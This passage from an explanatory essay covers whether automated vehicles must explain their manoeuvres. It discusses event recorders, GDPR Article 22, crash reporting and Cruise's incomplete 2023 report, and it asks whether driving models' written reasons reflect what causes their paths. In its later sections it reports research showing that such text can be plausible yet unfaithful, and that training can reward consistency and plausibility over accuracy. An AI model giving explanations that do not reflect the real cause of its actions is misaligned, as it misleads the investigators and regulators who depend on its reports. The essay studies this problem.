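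Some data cover only the moments around a triggering event. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that the field for camera images was blank in the draft until April 2026, when the working group on recorders agreed to make images mandatory from 7 seconds before the event to 7 seconds after it. A car at 50 km/h covers about 97 metres in 7 seconds, so the images would usually show how a pedestrian came to be in the road, but they might not show why the taxi had changed lanes two streets earlier. If a stop for steam doesn't count as a triggering event, there may be no images of it.

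The manufacturer also has to make the data retrievable through an electronic interface, in standard formats, with information on how to interpret them. An investigator could learn from this information that code 14 means "unclassified object", for example, without learning whether the object made the car brake.

Suppose the taxi's record contains these three entries before the stop:

| Time before the stop | Entry |
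|---|---|
| 3.1 seconds | Unclassified object in lane, 20 metres ahead |
| 2.9 seconds | Vehicle behind, closing quickly |
| 2.6 seconds | Braking begins |

The record doesn't establish that the object caused the braking. The order of events fits that explanation, and a car closing from behind is a reason not to brake, but the record would look the same if a software fault had triggered the brakes at that moment. A better test is to rerun the software on the stored sensor data, first with the steam and then with it removed. If the taxi stops in 100 of 100 runs with the steam and in 2 of 100 without it, the steam almost certainly caused the stop. This test requires the right software version and much more data than the three lines in the record.

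End-to-end driving models make decisions harder to explain, because they may not use a list of objects to plan their path. In October, Japan asked regulators to consider whether these models need their own requirements. It said that their decision-making is opaque, their behaviour is hard to reproduce and the root causes of accidents are hard to find.

None of the duties described in the law firms' accounts and the session summaries requires a manufacturer to tell anyone why a vehicle made a particular manoeuvre. The closest is the duty to investigate and report safety-relevant occurrences, since a good investigation would normally identify a cause. The recorder seems closer to level 3 of IEEE 7001's scale for investigators, a log that includes decisions, than to level 4, which adds the reasons for them.

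### Whether data protection law reaches a braking decision

People who can't get a reason for automated braking under vehicle rules might try the GDPR. Its right to an explanation of automated decisions depends on Article 22, so the braking would have to meet that article's conditions. The GDPR also applies only to personal data.

| Condition | Passenger whose taxi brakes for steam | Pedestrian whom a taxi detects and hits |
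|---|---|---|
| Personal data | The company has her name and destination, but the braking doesn't depend on them | Camera images, if someone could identify her from them |
| A decision about the person | Probably not | Disputable |
| Solely automated | Yes, unless a remote operator intervened | Yes, with the same exception |
| Legal or similarly significant effect | Not from an ordinary stop | Yes, if the manoeuvre contributed to her injury |

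The passenger's claim fails several conditions. If the taxi brakes hard enough to break her wrist, the effect becomes significant, but the software still braked because of something in the road and would have done so for any passenger.

The pedestrian's claim is stronger. Her picture could be personal data, no person made the decision, and an injury is at least as serious as being refused a phone contract. She could also cite *SCHUFA Holding*, in which the Court of Justice read "decision" broadly. In their guidelines on Article 22, European data protection authorities count a speeding fine based purely on a speed camera as an automated decision, even though nobody has profiled the driver. So she wouldn't have to show that the taxi had profiled her.

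The company's best reply is that the fine concerns an identified person and what she did, whereas the taxi would have treated anyone in her position the same way. Recital 71 of the GDPR supports this because it describes decisions that evaluate "personal aspects" of someone. Her position in the road is a fact about her, but only weakly a personal aspect.

If braking for a pedestrian were an Article 22 decision, the taxi company would need a law that allowed its taxis to do it, because she has no contract with the company and hasn't consented. Vehicle approval rules might count as such a law, but the law would also need suitable safeguards for her rights. The usual safeguards, such as having a person review the decision, make little sense for something that is over in two seconds. To avoid these problems, a court would probably hold that steering and braking aren't decisions about a person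 in the sense of Article 22.

Other decisions by a taxi company fit the article much better. If software analyses the cabin camera footage, flags a passenger for smoking and closes her account, it has evaluated her behaviour and made a decision about her. If she depends on the service to get to work, the effect might well be significant.

The injured pedestrian also has a simpler right that doesn't depend on Article 22. Under Article 15, she can ask for a copy of her personal data, which could include the footage in which she appears. The company might have to blur other people, and it might have deleted the footage already. The footage wouldn't explain the car's decision, but showing her on the crossing could help her greatly in a claim for damages.

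### What companies must tell regulators

American vehicle law doesn't entitle the pedestrian to a reason either, but it does require companies to report crashes. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety agency, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. In 2026 NHTSA sought approval to keep collecting these reports for another three years, with changes to reduce the burden on companies and focus the reports on safety-critical information.

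NHTSA is also preparing new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on behaviour after a crash, interactions with emergency responders and what vehicles show their users. The agency is taking comments until at least July 2027.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it a crime for companies to give the authorities false or misleading information relevant to vehicle safety, or to withhold such information when the law requires them to provide it. A more serious offence applies when someone dies or is seriously injured. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent more of them, without assigning blame. The government planned to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027.

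A crash in San Francisco shows why withheld information needs its own rule. On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise knew about the dragging the next morning, but its written report to NHTSA that day described the collision and left out what happened after the first stop. The omission hid the fact that the software had moved a car with a person trapped beneath it, and that any other car in the fleet might do the same. The report read instead as an account of a reckless human driver and a robotaxi that braked as hard as it could.

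Cruise had video of the whole event. According to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, staff planned to play the video in meetings with regulators and rely on it to show what had happened, but internet problems probably kept some regulators from seeing it clearly or in full. Nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. Even with a perfect connection, the video alone would have been a poor way to inform regulators, because a viewer who has just watched a collision may not notice a slow movement a few seconds later. One sentence describing the dragging would have removed all doubt.

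The penalties came from several authorities:

| Authority | Outcome | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | Settlement in June 2024 over incomplete information | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | Consent order in September 2024 over incomplete crash reports, with a plan to improve reporting | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice | Agreement in November 2024 in which Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation | $500,000 |

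Prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal case for three years, on condition that Cruise cooperated and improved its compliance. They called the report false because of what it left out. The draft of IEEE 7001 likewise doesn't count true but deceptive information as honest.

The fines total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company that General Motors had funded with billions. Losing its permission to operate did much more damage. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented how safe its vehicles were. Cruise disputed the department's account of what the company had shown officials. It stopped driverless operations nationwide within days of the suspension, and General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business in December 2024.

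The engineering firm Exponent, which worked with Quinn Emanuel, found that the taxi's software had misclassified the crash as a collision with the side of the car, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. A cabin announcement of "Side collision detected, pulling over" would have been an accurate explanation, because that classification caused the manoeuvre. Anyone who heard it and could see the woman would also have known that the software had made a serious mistake. Regulators needed to know both what the car had done and how its software had classified the crash.

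The recorder that the UN rules require would probably have captured the dragging. The car reached about 7 mph, at which 20 feet takes at least two seconds, so the pictures would show the dragging if the car moved off within about five seconds of the impact. But a recording only protects the public from an incomplete report if the authority obtains it and watches it to the end.

### Driving models that state reasons in words

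Exponent had to work out from data why the taxi pulled over. Some newer driving models produce a written reason as they drive, which seems to be what an investigator wants.

Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one such model. It takes in camera pictures and the car's recent movement, and a language model writes a short text about what the car should do and why, such as slowing down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing. A separate component then calculates the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds, using the language model's internal signals, which include the text. The text can influence the driving because it comes before the path, but it isn't guaranteed to, since the component that calculates the path can also draw directly on the pictures and the car's movement.

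The model learned to write these texts from examples that link a driving decision to its causes in the scene. People and other AI models prepared the examples afterwards from recorded drives, so the examples are plausible accounts of why a driver acted. A model that imitates them well will produce explanations that sound right, whether or not they give the actual cause of its own path.

Suppose such a model stops the vehicle at a crossing and outputs the text "Stopping for the pedestrian." Researchers can compare this text with the path in several ways.

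| Test | What the researcher does | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Checks whether the path really contains a stop | The text names the right action, though perhaps for the wrong reason |
| Changed text | Replaces the text with "The road is clear, continue" and calculates the path again | If the car now drives on, the text affects the driving |
| Changed scene | Removes the pedestrian from the pictures | If the car now drives on, the pedestrian was a cause of the stop |

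Nvidia's researchers trained the model to make its text consistent with its path. They translated each path into simple actions, such as slowing down or turning left, and rewarded the model when these matched the actions in the text. They also rewarded it for text that another AI model rated as well reasoned. By their measures, this training improved consistency by 37% and reasoning quality by 45%.

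A passenger would probably welcome both improvements, since viewers in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues lost the most confidence when a car announced one action and performed another. The improvements are less useful to an investigator. A model can become more consistent just by getting better at predicting its own path and writing text to match. The explanation "Stopping for the pedestrian" would still count as consistent if a red light had caused the stop. And rewarding reasoning that looks good to a judge is close to rewarding plausibility, which Jin and colleagues warn against.

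*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested whether the written reasoning of driving models affects the paths they plan. The researchers trained several models to reason in words and then plan a path, using a dataset of driving scenes from which they could remove one kind of information at a time. Removing the car's own motion and its navigation instructions made the planned paths much worse, but removing the written reasoning hardly changed their quality. While planning, the models also attended more to the motion and navigation data than to the text. The paper suggests that the reasoning in these models is a by-product of training and doesn't cause the plan.

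This is strong evidence that the text isn't a step in the decision, at least for models trained this way, but weaker evidence that the text is inaccurate. The text and the path could both depend on the pedestrian without the text affecting the path, just as a speedometer shows a car's speed correctly without changing it. Only the changed-scene test can show whether both depend on the pedestrian, and it has to be run on the scene in question, because a model's explanations can be accurate for pedestrians at crossings but inaccurate for steam.

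More researchers can now do such tests. In January 2026 Nvidia released Alpamayo 1, a 10-billion-parameter model that anyone can download and that produces a driving path together with its reasoning.

An investigator can draw some conclusions from such a text without establishing what caused the manoeuvre. Suppose a taxi hits a cyclist, and two seconds earlier its model had generated the text "Cyclist ahead, keep to the left." If the pictures confirm that the cyclist was there, the company can hardly claim that its system never registered him. But a text that mentioned only a parked van would not show that the system had missed the cyclist, because a short text leaves out most of what the model processes.

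The investigator also needs the text that the car produced at the time. A language model can produce a different reason each time it runs, so a company that generated the text again after a crash could, even unintentionally, pick a version that made the system look better. The investigator would also need the original sensor data and the same version of the model to test whether the stated reason was the real one, by removing the cyclist from the scene and seeing whether the car still keeps to the left.
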